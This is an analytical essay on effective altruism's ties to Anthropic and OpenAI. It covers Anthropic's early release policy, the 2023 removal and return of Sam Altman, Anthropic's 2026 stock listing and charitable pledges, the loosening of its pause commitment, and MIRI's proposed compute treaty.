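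In its clearest public statement, in March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating what the most advanced models could do, and that it had begun to release Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

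As worded, this policy covers publishing and releasing models. Anthropic did not promise to stop training better models, or never to release its best one. Its pitch to investors a month later was therefore consistent with the wording, but hardly with the impression many supporters had formed.

Outsiders can't establish whether the founders broke a promise without a record of what they told investors in 2021. The accounts of private conversations are second-hand, and an investor can easily mistake a founder's hopes for a policy. But while Anthropic was raising money and recruiting from people who feared a race, it benefited from their belief that it had made such a promise, and it did little to correct them.

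### The investor who said no

Wei Dai, the early LessWrong contributor who had criticised MIRI's plans, had a chance to invest in Anthropic and declined. He did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or its views on safety, or to take part in something that he thought increased the risk of human extinction. He also worried that owning shares would bias him in the company's favour.

Tallinn had considered the same objections. He recalled that he hesitated because he might seem to endorse Anthropic, and that he discussed the investment with Soares and Yudkowsky around that time. His policy was to invest in AI and spend the profits on AI safety. He reasoned that well-known founders could raise the money elsewhere, so his refusal would change little. If AI advanced quickly, his shares would rise in value, and he would have more to give when safety work needed it most.

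The plan works as a hedge only if the investment does little to speed up AI, so it matters whether 21 of 22 venture capital firms really turned Anthropic down. Tallinn also accepted that his reasoning looked worse under functional decision theory, an idea from MIRI's circle. Under that theory, people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. One worried investor's refusal may change nothing, but if all such investors refuse, the company may have trouble starting.

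Dai did not want this defence of his decision. He doubted that different people's choices are linked closely enough for the theory to apply, and said he had relied mostly on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. Tallinn said that a world in which he had declined did not seem obviously better to him. By then he had owned part of Anthropic for about four years, and Dai had wanted to avoid judging from that kind of position.

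## What part did effective altruism play in the removal of Sam Altman?

The Amodeis had just left OpenAI when they founded Anthropic in early 2021, and Karnofsky, Daniela's husband, was still on OpenAI's board. He resigned from the board that year because of the conflict of interest. In September OpenAI (2021) announced that Helen Toner was joining the board, and Altman said he was "delighted". Toner was director of strategy at the Georgetown research centre that Matheny had founded with Open Philanthropy's money. She had previously worked on AI strategy at Open Philanthropy.

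OpenAI took Karnofsky's name off its website at about the time it added Toner's, and some observers guessed that he had suggested her, which may well be true. But the grant that put Karnofsky on the board covered three years, to 2020, and Toner does not seem to have held a seat reserved for Open Philanthropy.

### From nine directors to six

At the end of 2021 the board had nine members, two of them with documented ties to effective altruism.

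| Director | Position | Tie to effective altruism | In November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | None known | Lost his job and his seat |
| Greg Brockman | Chairman | None known | Lost his seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | None known | Voted for removal |
| Adam D'Angelo | Head of the question-and-answer site Quora | None known | Voted for removal |
| Helen Toner | Policy researcher | Had worked at Open Philanthropy | Voted for removal |
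| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | On the UK board of the Centre for Effective Altruism | Voted for removal |
| Reid Hoffman | Investor and co-founder of LinkedIn | None known | Had left |
| Shivon Zilis | Executive at Musk's company Neuralink | None known | Had left |
| Will Hurd | Former Republican congressman | None known | Had left |

During the crisis an OpenAI spokesman said that none of the directors were effective altruists. The Daily Beast answered that McCauley sat on the Centre for Effective Altruism's UK board alongside MacAskill, and that she and Toner were on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had grown out of the Future of Humanity Institute. The denial is hard to defend in McCauley's case. The Daily Beast also wrote that all the remaining directors had tacit or explicit links to the movement, but there is no good evidence of any for Sutskever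 or D'Angelo.

Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd all left the board during 2023. Hoffman had co-founded a competitor, Inflection, and Hurd was running for president. Their departures reduced the board from nine directors to six, so removing Altman required four votes instead of five. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

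The directors could not agree on who should fill the empty seats. Much of the evidence comes from Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) published extracts from the thousands of pages that the court unsealed in January 2026. OpenAI had considered four AI safety researchers: Christiano, Steinhardt, Cotra and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. The first three had worked for or advised Open Philanthropy. Toner testified that Altman generally proposed people from commercial startups instead, and that he did much to deadlock the board.

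### What the directors held against Altman

Toner said that the removal began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns, according to the court reporting in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). After he had talked to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, they asked him for evidence. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. In May 2026, Sutskever told the jury that such behaviour did not help with any "grand goal", including building safe AGI (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026).

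Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. In September 2022, she had written her complaints in a document that she apparently shared with Altman. She described "constant panic" and priorities that kept changing. She later testified that her concerns were "completely management related".

In McCauley's deposition, a lawyer read out six incidents and asked whether each had contributed to the decision. She agreed that they all had:

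- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He told directors that the safety board, which reviewed models before release, had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
- He did not tell them about a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the safety board's review.
- He did not tell them before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- He misrepresented McCauley as having said that Toner should obviously leave the board.
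- He misrepresented the legal department as having said that a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a safety review.

Toner told *The Wall Street Journal* in December 2023 that the removal was about trust, not AI safety, as Fortune (2023) reported. But the two seem hard to separate, because four of the six incidents on McCauley's list involved a safety review or a safety expert. The directors objected because they thought Altman had misled them, often about safety. Directors who cared less about safety might have let some of it pass.

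Other complaints had nothing to do with safety. Altman was supposed to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. At a dinner, D'Angelo heard questions about OpenAI's startup fund. He asked for details, and the board learned that Altman owned the fund. Altman also wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd's campaign while expecting Hurd to return to the board. He dropped the idea when Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo told him it was inappropriate.

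D'Angelo had his own grievance against Altman. In April 2023, Altman emailed the board that D'Angelo should probably step down because Quora's chatbot service, Poe, used models from OpenAI and its competitors. The board had already discussed conflicts of interest and decided to rule out only ties to companies that trained competing models, which Quora did not do. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had begun to supervise them more closely.

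Zilis, a friend of Musk's with no known link to effective altruism, shared some of this discontent. She testified that the whole board had expressed "extreme concern" that it learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. (Toner found out from screenshots on Twitter.) But a complaint about Altman did not have to lead to his removal. Zilis sent him a message of support after the board dismissed him.

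The directors' investigation had serious gaps. Sutskever had not spoken to the lawyer whose advice Altman had supposedly misrepresented, and he later admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review. He also had not contacted several other people his memo named as witnesses. He said he had not thought to, because he fully believed Murati. He learned from this "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

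Altman told the jury that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI against Musk. But Musk's case was about OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, so the verdict does not settle who was telling the truth in 2023.

Everyone who testified had reasons to present events in a particular way. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had failed badly. Sutskever's evidence deserves some extra weight because it went against his financial interest. In May 2026 he still owned about $7 billion of OpenAI, and he was accusing its chief executive of dishonesty while the company prepared to go public.

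### From the removal to the return

On Thursday 16 November 2023, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reconstructs much of what followed from trial exhibits. The board announced the decision on Friday and said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board also removed Brockman as a director.

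Hardly anyone at OpenAI knew beforehand that the board planned to remove Altman. Sutskever had sent his memo as a disappearing email, and only to the three independent directors. He feared that if Altman learned of their discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". The secrecy allowed the board to reach a vote, but it also meant that nobody had prepared the staff, the investors or Microsoft. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way.

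Altman and Brockman started calling people. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley and other directors heard that the two men were telling employees, "There's been an evil coup." The directors still did not explain their decision in any detail, and employees had little information with which to challenge that account.

Over the weekend the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would go against its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Her answer was defensible as a statement about the nonprofit's purpose, since the directors' duty was to humanity and not to the company's survival, but it was a terrible thing to tell people whose jobs and shares were at risk. Sutskever thought it could be true only in extreme circumstances, and did not think these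 qualified.

The board had counted on Murati to steady the company, but she supported Altman's return. She exchanged 78 text messages with him between Sunday evening and Monday morning. At about 2:30 a.m. he asked whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Directionally very bad." The directors wanted a new chief executive that night, and they appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Toner later said that Murati had waited to see which way things would go, without realising that her own choice would determine it.

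On Monday employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to a new Microsoft subsidiary. More than 750 signed it within days. Murati's name was at the top, and Sutskever signed too. He testified that he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed.

The employees probably had motives besides loyalty to Altman. While Microsoft was preparing to hire them, OpenAI's chief operating officer estimated in a message that paying for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. Many also sincerely resented being kept uninformed. The letter attacked the way the board had dismissed Altman, and Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

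Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, denied demanding Altman's return. ABC7 News reports that he described Microsoft's role as an effort to stabilise OpenAI, with plans to hire Altman and other staff if necessary. Those plans still strengthened the employees' position, because they could now threaten to leave without risking unemployment. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not keep the staff or replace the computing power that OpenAI depended on.

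According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Altman's return was settled on Tuesday 21 November. Toner and McCauley resigned from the board, and Sutskever lost his seat. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", though Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had moved too quickly, without a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. It attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development.

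That agrees with Toner's account, but outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale reached its conclusions. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial about Altman, who had earlier proposed Taylor as a director. Zilis testified that she was most concerned that the public had not learned what the investigators found.

### The talks with Anthropic

While the board was looking for a chief executive, it discussed a merger with Anthropic in which Dario Amodei would run the combined company. Toner, one of the board members considering the merger, had worked at Open Philanthropy, which Amodei's brother-in-law, Holden Karnofsky, used to lead. At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked him about these connections one at a time, from Toner to Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky and the Amodeis.

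Sutskever remembered hearing about the proposal from Toner on a board call, probably on Saturday 18 November. The directors then spoke to Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all.

Toner denied this in public. Marketing AI Institute quotes her as writing that she "wasn't the one" who made the call happen, and that Sutskever was wrong about the other directors' support. She was less dismissive of the idea itself at the trial where, according to Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, she described it as one option among difficult choices when the whole executive team was threatening to resign.

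It is still unclear who made the first approach. Sutskever did not know. Palazzolo reported during the crisis, in *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, that OpenAI's board had approached Amodei and at least three other executives, including Nat Friedman, a former head of the software site GitHub.

The timing suggests that the merger was an emergency measure rather than the reason for removing Altman. The directors had planned to replace him with Murati, and they turned to outsiders when that plan failed. Sutskever was also unlikely to have supported a plan to put Amodei in charge. His memo included an old dispute in which Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Sutskever blamed Altman for not rejecting those terms outright.

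### Was it an effective altruist coup?

Toner and McCauley supplied half of the votes, and the removal needed both. They had also wanted a safety expert on the board, and most of the candidates were close to Open Philanthropy. Weeks before the vote, Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Someone who already suspected effective altruists of trying to take over OpenAI could see all of this as part of the attempt.

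But the removal depended just as much on Sutskever and D'Angelo. Sutskever started the discussions, favoured dismissal and wrote the memo. D'Angelo probably asked for it, and Murati provided most of the screenshots. None of the three is known to have belonged to the effective altruism movement. Toner's article had annoyed Sutskever so much that he talked to Altman about asking her to leave the board, and at one point he supported the idea. He voted with her a few weeks later, most likely because both had come to distrust Altman.

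The board had the legal power to remove Altman, however badly it used that power, so "coup" is also the wrong word. Nobody has produced evidence that Karnofsky, Moskovitz or anyone else in the movement outside the board planned the removal or knew of it beforehand.

It is harder to say how much effective altruism affected Toner's and McCauley's judgement. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving honesty and resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026), and she had said much the same in a May 2024 podcast (Hetzner, 2024). Still, people who believe that AI could endanger everyone have more reason than most directors to act on a chief executive's evasions. McCauley said that the board's doubts grew at a time when the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher". But Sutskever had similar worries without belonging to the movement, so those worries alone do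 not show that there was an effective altruist plot.

The directors' inexperience explains more of what went wrong than their philosophy. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced" in "board matters". On the movement's own forum, several people were baffled that the directors had kept silent when a list of examples might have won over some of the staff. One suspected that they had followed lawyers' advice to say nothing.

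### The backlash

Effective altruism took much of the blame before the reasons for the removal were known. On the Monday of the crisis, Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, linked the crisis to the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX a year earlier. Orlowski (2023), in *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism*, wrote that OpenAI had been founded on the movement's principles and that its board was made up of enthusiasts for the movement. Neither of Orlowski's claims is accurate, since Altman and Musk did not start OpenAI as an effective altruist project and only two of its six directors had documented ties to the movement.

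The story of a failed coup lasted anyway. A year after FTX collapsed, many people in the technology industry were ready to believe that effective altruists were reckless with other people's companies. The movement's supporters noticed that some OpenAI researchers, including people whose safety work they respected, now strongly disliked the movement. OpenAI insisted that it had no effective altruists on its board, a sign of how unwelcome the label had become.

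Tallinn told the news site Semafor that the crisis had shown that voluntary governance schemes inspired by effective altruism were fragile, and that "the world should not rely on such governance working as intended". He was questioning whether companies could be trusted to restrain themselves, though some readers thought he was rejecting the movement. His doubts also applied to Anthropic, in which he had invested, because its Long-Term Benefit Trust relies on the same power to choose and dismiss directors.

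Others on the forum argued about whether the movement had made a mistake. One saw no obvious error and thought people had handled a difficult situation as well as they could. Another still thought $30 million had been a reasonable price for a seat on OpenAI's board, and that the mistake had been losing the seat. At the start of 2023, people concerned with AI safety held a sizeable share of the board's seats. A year later, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were all off the board.

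In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board together with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, who ran the delivery company Instacart. None of the three had a significant connection to effective altruism. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she had worried the replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience". Christiano, one of the candidates the old board had deadlocked over, joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation also made him a non-voting observer on the company's board.

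## How close are effective altruism and Anthropic now?

After Altman returned to OpenAI in November 2023, effective altruists had little say in how the company was run. They still had family, staff and financial ties to Anthropic, and in 2025 two of the best-known people from Open Philanthropy went to work there. In November 2026 Anthropic's stock market listing made its founders and many of its employees some of the largest potential donors in the world. By then several prominent people in AI safety had turned against the company.

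### From Open Philanthropy to Anthropic

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. That July he explained the decision to Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that he was "not exactly a neutral party", because he was married to the company's president. The marriage also gave him a large financial stake in Anthropic. One of his reasons for taking the job was that nobody would have considered him independent even at a nonprofit, so he gave up less than most people would by joining a company. He did not think that everyone who worried about AI should do the same.

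Carlsmith followed in November 2025, after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead the team that produced Cotra's forecast and his own 2021 report on power-seeking AI. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) says the team wanted a thoughtful reader who did not trust Open Philanthropy's staff to be able to follow their reasoning and find the mistakes. Carlsmith's new job was to help design Claude's character and its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and why. He wrote significant parts of the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, and Karnofsky also contributed.

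Carlsmith joined Anthropic despite doubts about its safety. He wrote that the technology AI companies were building had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that none of them, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for superintelligence. But he thought whether a company does good overall was a separate question from whether one person can do good by working there. Somebody will decide what values a widely used AI is trained to have, and a philosopher who has spent years studying how AI might go wrong could improve those decisions.

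There is a serious case against such moves. A respected critic who joins a company makes it look more trustworthy and is less free to criticise it afterwards. Carlsmith showed his post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, though he said he was speaking only for himself. The moves also leave fewer experienced people outside the companies to check what they do. Karnofsky and Carlsmith both shaped how the field's largest funder thought about AI, and now work for a company whose conduct that funder has to judge.

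### Would the other companies slow down?

Many critics think of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Every company would prefer that they all slowed down, but none dares to do it alone, so they all go faster than they would like. On this view, a company that races helps cause the problem, even if it races only because the others do.

Karnofsky told Wiblin that this was "not at all what's going on in AI". He thought too many people in charge did not believe in the risks, or did not care, and would race regardless of what anyone else did. He expected them to be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, since they would have a better chance of winning and could hire the people who wanted to work at the frontier.

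He also considered what would happen if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies. He thought progress would slow a little, because the companies would lose some talented researchers, and he would welcome the slowdown. But he expected the remaining companies to take most of the money and talent, and thought the world would end up worse off.

Karnofsky's alternative came partly from Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals, which included funding campaigns that asked food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Passing a law was slow, but a company might give in to ten protesters, because the change was cheap and the publicity was bad. Karnofsky wanted people to find precautions for AI that every company could adopt without losing the race. He accepted that these would improve the situation without making it good, and that the risk could not become low without government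 rules.

The comparison with the egg campaigns is useful but incomplete, because the campaigners put pressure on food companies from outside and did not own shares in them. An Anthropic employee can invent a cheap precaution, but is badly placed to organise a protest when the company rejects an expensive one.

Karnofsky's view of the other companies also looks less secure than it did in 2025. By September 2026, as Forlini reported, Altman and Dario Amodei were both warning loudly about AI, and Trump had rejected an international slowdown. In October, Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's stock market filing that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it, but would slow its most advanced work only if the rest of the industry did too, as a company in a prisoner's dilemma would. Karnofsky could still answer that one determined competitor is enough to keep the race going.

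### How the Amodeis describe the movement

In 2023 Dario Amodei said on a *New York Times* podcast that he did not consider himself an effective altruist, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". Two years later Daniela went further, calling the term outdated and telling *Wired*, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism."

Shultz, a hostile commentator, thinks the siblings are being dishonest and compares their remarks with older ones. The website for Daniela's 2017 wedding to Karnofsky described the couple as "both excited about effective altruism". In a 2010 post for GiveWell's blog, Dario explained how he chose where to give $10,000, using the kind of calculation that effective altruists make. He compared a charity that prevented tuberculosis in adults with one that vaccinated children, and at first favoured the tuberculosis charity because he thought an adult's death was perhaps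 two or three times as bad as an infant's. He later changed his mind.

Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic founder, tells a similar story about how he and Dario became friends. As doctoral students, they shared a car to an event and spent the journey discussing which charities could do the most good. Kaplan joked in 2025 that they had "so much largesse" to give away, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

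Dario's statement is easy to defend, because he admitted his sympathy and people can agree with much of a movement without belonging to it. Daniela's is harder to accept as a full account, because she is married to one of the movement's leading figures and had been enthusiastic about it herself. She may well have changed her mind in eight years. The collapse of FTX had also given people in business a good reason to avoid the effective altruist label.

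Anthropic has changed as well. It had about 40 employees in early 2022 and 5,300 by the time of the listing, so most of its staff joined long after it stopped recruiting mainly from the AI safety community. Anthropic (2026) announced that its Long-Term Benefit Trust had appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, in January 2026. His career was in law and international affairs rather than in effective altruist organisations.

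### The listing

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier stock market listing, and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Trading began the next day. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the shares closed that day at $97.17, which made Anthropic worth about $1.76 trillion, and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November.

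The price then fell to just below $83 before recovering to $91.88 on 4 December, according to figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). Nolan wrote in late November that the company's value had fallen closer to $1 trillion. That probably exaggerates the fall, because the lower figure seems to leave out shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, which the $1.76 trillion includes. The price on 3 December was about 15% below the first day's close.

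### What people have promised, transferred and spent

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Dario described the pledge in a January 2026 essay, in which he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Together the founders own about 1.69 billion shares, so the pledge covers about 1.35 billion, which were worth $112 billion at a share price of $83. The fall in the share price between 19 November and 3 December reduced the value of the pledged shares by about $19 billion.

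The founders' pledge is not a contract. In the filing, Anthropic described their promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They have not decided when they will give or to whom, and they cannot sell most of their shares until late 2027 unless an earlier release date in their agreement applies.

The staff have a separate programme, which about half of them have joined. For each share an employee pledges to charity, Anthropic adds three if the employee is longer-serving and one if they are newer. If someone who joined early pledges 100 shares, charities should eventually receive 400. The Information's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reports that the cost of these promises appeared as a large non-cash expense in the figures Anthropic gave to prospective investors. The other shareholders in effect pay for the extra shares, because each then owns a slightly smaller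 part of the company.

In October 2026 Anthropic also created a Public Benefit Fund and put 5% of its shares into it. Its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set level. The technology news site *TechCrunch* reported that this level was the listing price, in which case the next addition could come at $124.50 a share.

The largest promises, valued at $83 a share, and the smaller ones that Anthropic has made in dollars stood as follows in late November:

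| Promise | Value | What had happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | Pledged, but the founders can withdraw it |
| Staff pledges | About $20 billion | Pledged. Many employees cannot give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match | About $46 billion | Promised in shares |
| Public Benefit Fund | About $70 billion | Transferred to a company that Anthropic owns, with no date for spending it |
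| Research and action on AI and jobs | $200 million | Committed |
| Claude Corps, which places young workers in nonprofits | $150 million | Pledged |
| Nonprofits in the San Francisco area | $50 million | Committed up to the end of 2027, with the first $500,000 paid out |
| Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards | $40 million | Paid, as political spending and not as charity |

The four promises of shares come to nearly $250 billion, compared with the $617 billion Americans gave to all charities in 2025. But of everything in the table, charities and campaigners had definitely received only about $40.5 million, nearly all of it for political advocacy. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since Anthropic may have spent some of the money meant for research on jobs and for Claude Corps.

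Even after shares leave the company, the money may take years to reach people who need it. Many employees are expected to use donor-advised funds. A donor gets the tax deduction when giving to such a fund and decides later which charities receive the money, and no law requires the fund to pay out a minimum each year. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told AsiaOne that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expected people in AI to give sooner than earlier generations did, because they feel the technology is both very promising and extremely dangerous.

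The founders can give away nearly all their ordinary shares without losing control. They hold their 50.1% of the votes through a jointly owned company, and each founder remains a member, with a say in those votes, by keeping 2% of the ordinary shares he or she had at the listing (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The shares that Anthropic adds to its employees' gifts carry no votes. Two charities already own voting shares, but they have irrevocably signed their votes over to Dario (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

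### Who will get the money?

Nobody knows yet how much money will go to causes that effective altruists favour. Some employees have reportedly said they will give part of their donations to the movement's organisations. Coefficient Giving is well placed to advise them because it has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and effective altruism itself. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money to become available. In 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake in Anthropic to a nonprofit, which they have not named, so that they would not profit from it personally.

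Other gifts have little to do with the movement. The first $500,000 for the San Francisco area went to a food bank, a homeless shelter, a community charity called GLIDE and a firefighters' toy programme. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that at least one founder would soon give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the new fund might give money directly to particular groups of people, with workers who lose out to AI as its main example. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

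Some people suspect that giving has become a test of loyalty. In *Effective Altruism's big payday*, the philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026) retells a former employee's story about his job interview at Anthropic. The interviewer asked whether he would commit two-thirds of his shares to charity, and he could not tell whether the job depended on his answer. He said yes, but resigned before he received any shares. His account alone does not establish that Anthropic had such a policy. Stock also complains more broadly that people who judge actions by their results can easily persuade themselves that getting rich is for the general good. The founders' pledges weaken this complaint somewhat, because someone who gives away 80% accepts a real loss, but the founders are free to break them.

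### The weaker promise to stop

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic also promised not to train or release more dangerous models until it had precautions to match, and to pause if the precautions were late. Many people in AI safety regarded this as the best evidence that Anthropic differed from its competitors.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version, which separated the precautions Anthropic would take by itself from those it thought the whole industry should take. Anthropic promised regular reports on the risks of its models and published a list of safety goals, but it dropped the general promise to stop. Broadly, it would now delay a dangerous model if it believed it had a significant lead over its competitors, but not necessarily if they were close behind.

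Kaplan argued that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky, who once ran the movement's largest funder, had worked on the new version, which loosened the best-known safety promise in the industry, and he defended it publicly. He reasoned, as he had to Wiblin, that if other companies will race regardless, a pause by the most careful one would do little good and might do harm.

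This argument is coherent, but the founders could have made it in 2023. They already knew they had competitors when they promised to pause, and the promise was valuable mainly because it would bind them when stopping was expensive. Anthropic's supporters can reply that a promise the company would never have kept was worth little, and that regular risk reports give outsiders something they can check. People who joined or defended the company because of the old promise still had good reason to feel let down.

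The listing added to their worries. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thought this warning was far too brief and that Anthropic was playing down the danger to sound like a normal company. The business plan troubled him more, because it relied on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to build more powerful ones with little human help. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. MIRI had warned about the same process since the early 2000s.

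### Coxon, Adler and the protest

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over safety concerns, and newspapers around the world reported it. He thought the company was being reckless in continuing to develop advanced AI. On the day of Anthropic's listing, he spoke outside the company's San Francisco headquarters, where more than 100 protesters were demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement. In New York that day, Daniela Amodei told the audience at the stock exchange that Anthropic was unusual because it put safety first.

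Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and later co-founded a group that sets safety standards for AI companies, was harsher. He told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

Anthropic takes more precautions than many of its competitors, but a careful company can still be the most dangerous one if it is the first to build something that nobody can control. Adler did not say how many researchers he meant, and no survey shows how common the view is. Some of the people who know the company best disagree, including Karnofsky, who said in 2025 that safety was what it "ultimately" cared about most.

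An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had tried to create a race to the top on safety, and added, "We remain true to our vision". The spokesperson was repeating the founders' original argument and did not address Adler's point that a successful Anthropic might itself be the danger.

### Too much doom, or too close to the industry?

Safety researchers called Anthropic reckless, while the Trump administration accused effective altruists of frightening people about AI. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, attacked the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called its ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian".

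Hegseth's remark came from a dispute in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "strong arm" the armed forces. The remark was not really about predictions of doom, since a person could think that AI poses no threat to human survival and still want both limits.

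Critics of the administration told Forlini that the attacks were a distraction from what the public already felt. In a *Politico* poll, 63% of Americans said that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, far more people than have ever belonged to the movement. The poll does not show that they are right. The administration is correct that effective altruists helped to spread the idea, since they spent years and hundreds of millions of dollars publicizing the danger. But calling the idea's supporters left-wing or un-American does not show that the idea is wrong.

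On the day Anthropic listed, Williams published the opposite complaint, that effective altruism is too close to the AI companies to stop them. He wanted humanists to take the lead instead.

The money makes his worry about independence hard to dismiss. If charities expect to receive Anthropic shares, a law that halved the share price would also halve the value of those donations. Moskovitz and Tuna partly addressed this problem by giving up any personal profit, but the nonprofit that now owns their stake still gains when Anthropic does well. Even if no one is corrupt, a charity may decide that campaigning against its donors' employer is not the best use of its time.

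Karnofsky's case for working inside the companies is one answer to Williams. There is also evidence that ties to the industry do not silence everyone. Coxon and Adler both worked at leading companies and then criticised Anthropic in the strongest terms, though Coxon resigned before he spoke at the protest. Open Philanthropy had for years funded groups that wanted stricter rules, despite its connections to Anthropic. Williams makes a stronger case that the movement has conflicts of interest than that it is unable to act, and those conflicts will become harder to manage as donations in Anthropic shares grow.

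### What MIRI asks for now

MIRI has no such stake in Anthropic's plan. It has given up hope that alignment research will be ready in time, and since 2024 it has put most of its effort into persuading governments and the public. It wants an international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely.

In late 2025 MIRI researchers published a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10²². Owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them where inspectors could monitor them. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, because these could let developers build a dangerous system while staying below the limit.

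In 2023, Anthropic told investors that its next model would need ten times the computation that the treaty would allow, so the treaty would end the company's main business. Karnofsky agrees with MIRI that only government rules can make the risk low, but he is working on precautions that companies can afford while they continue to build more powerful AI. MIRI wants governments to make them stop building it.

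## Did these ties speed up AI or make it safer?

Neither MIRI nor Karnofsky can show what the AI industry would look like if effective altruists had stayed out of it, and the whole argument depends on that comparison. For example, the safety-minded people at OpenAI brought the boom forward by a month if Google would have released a popular chatbot a month after ChatGPT anyway, but by three years if Google would have waited that long.

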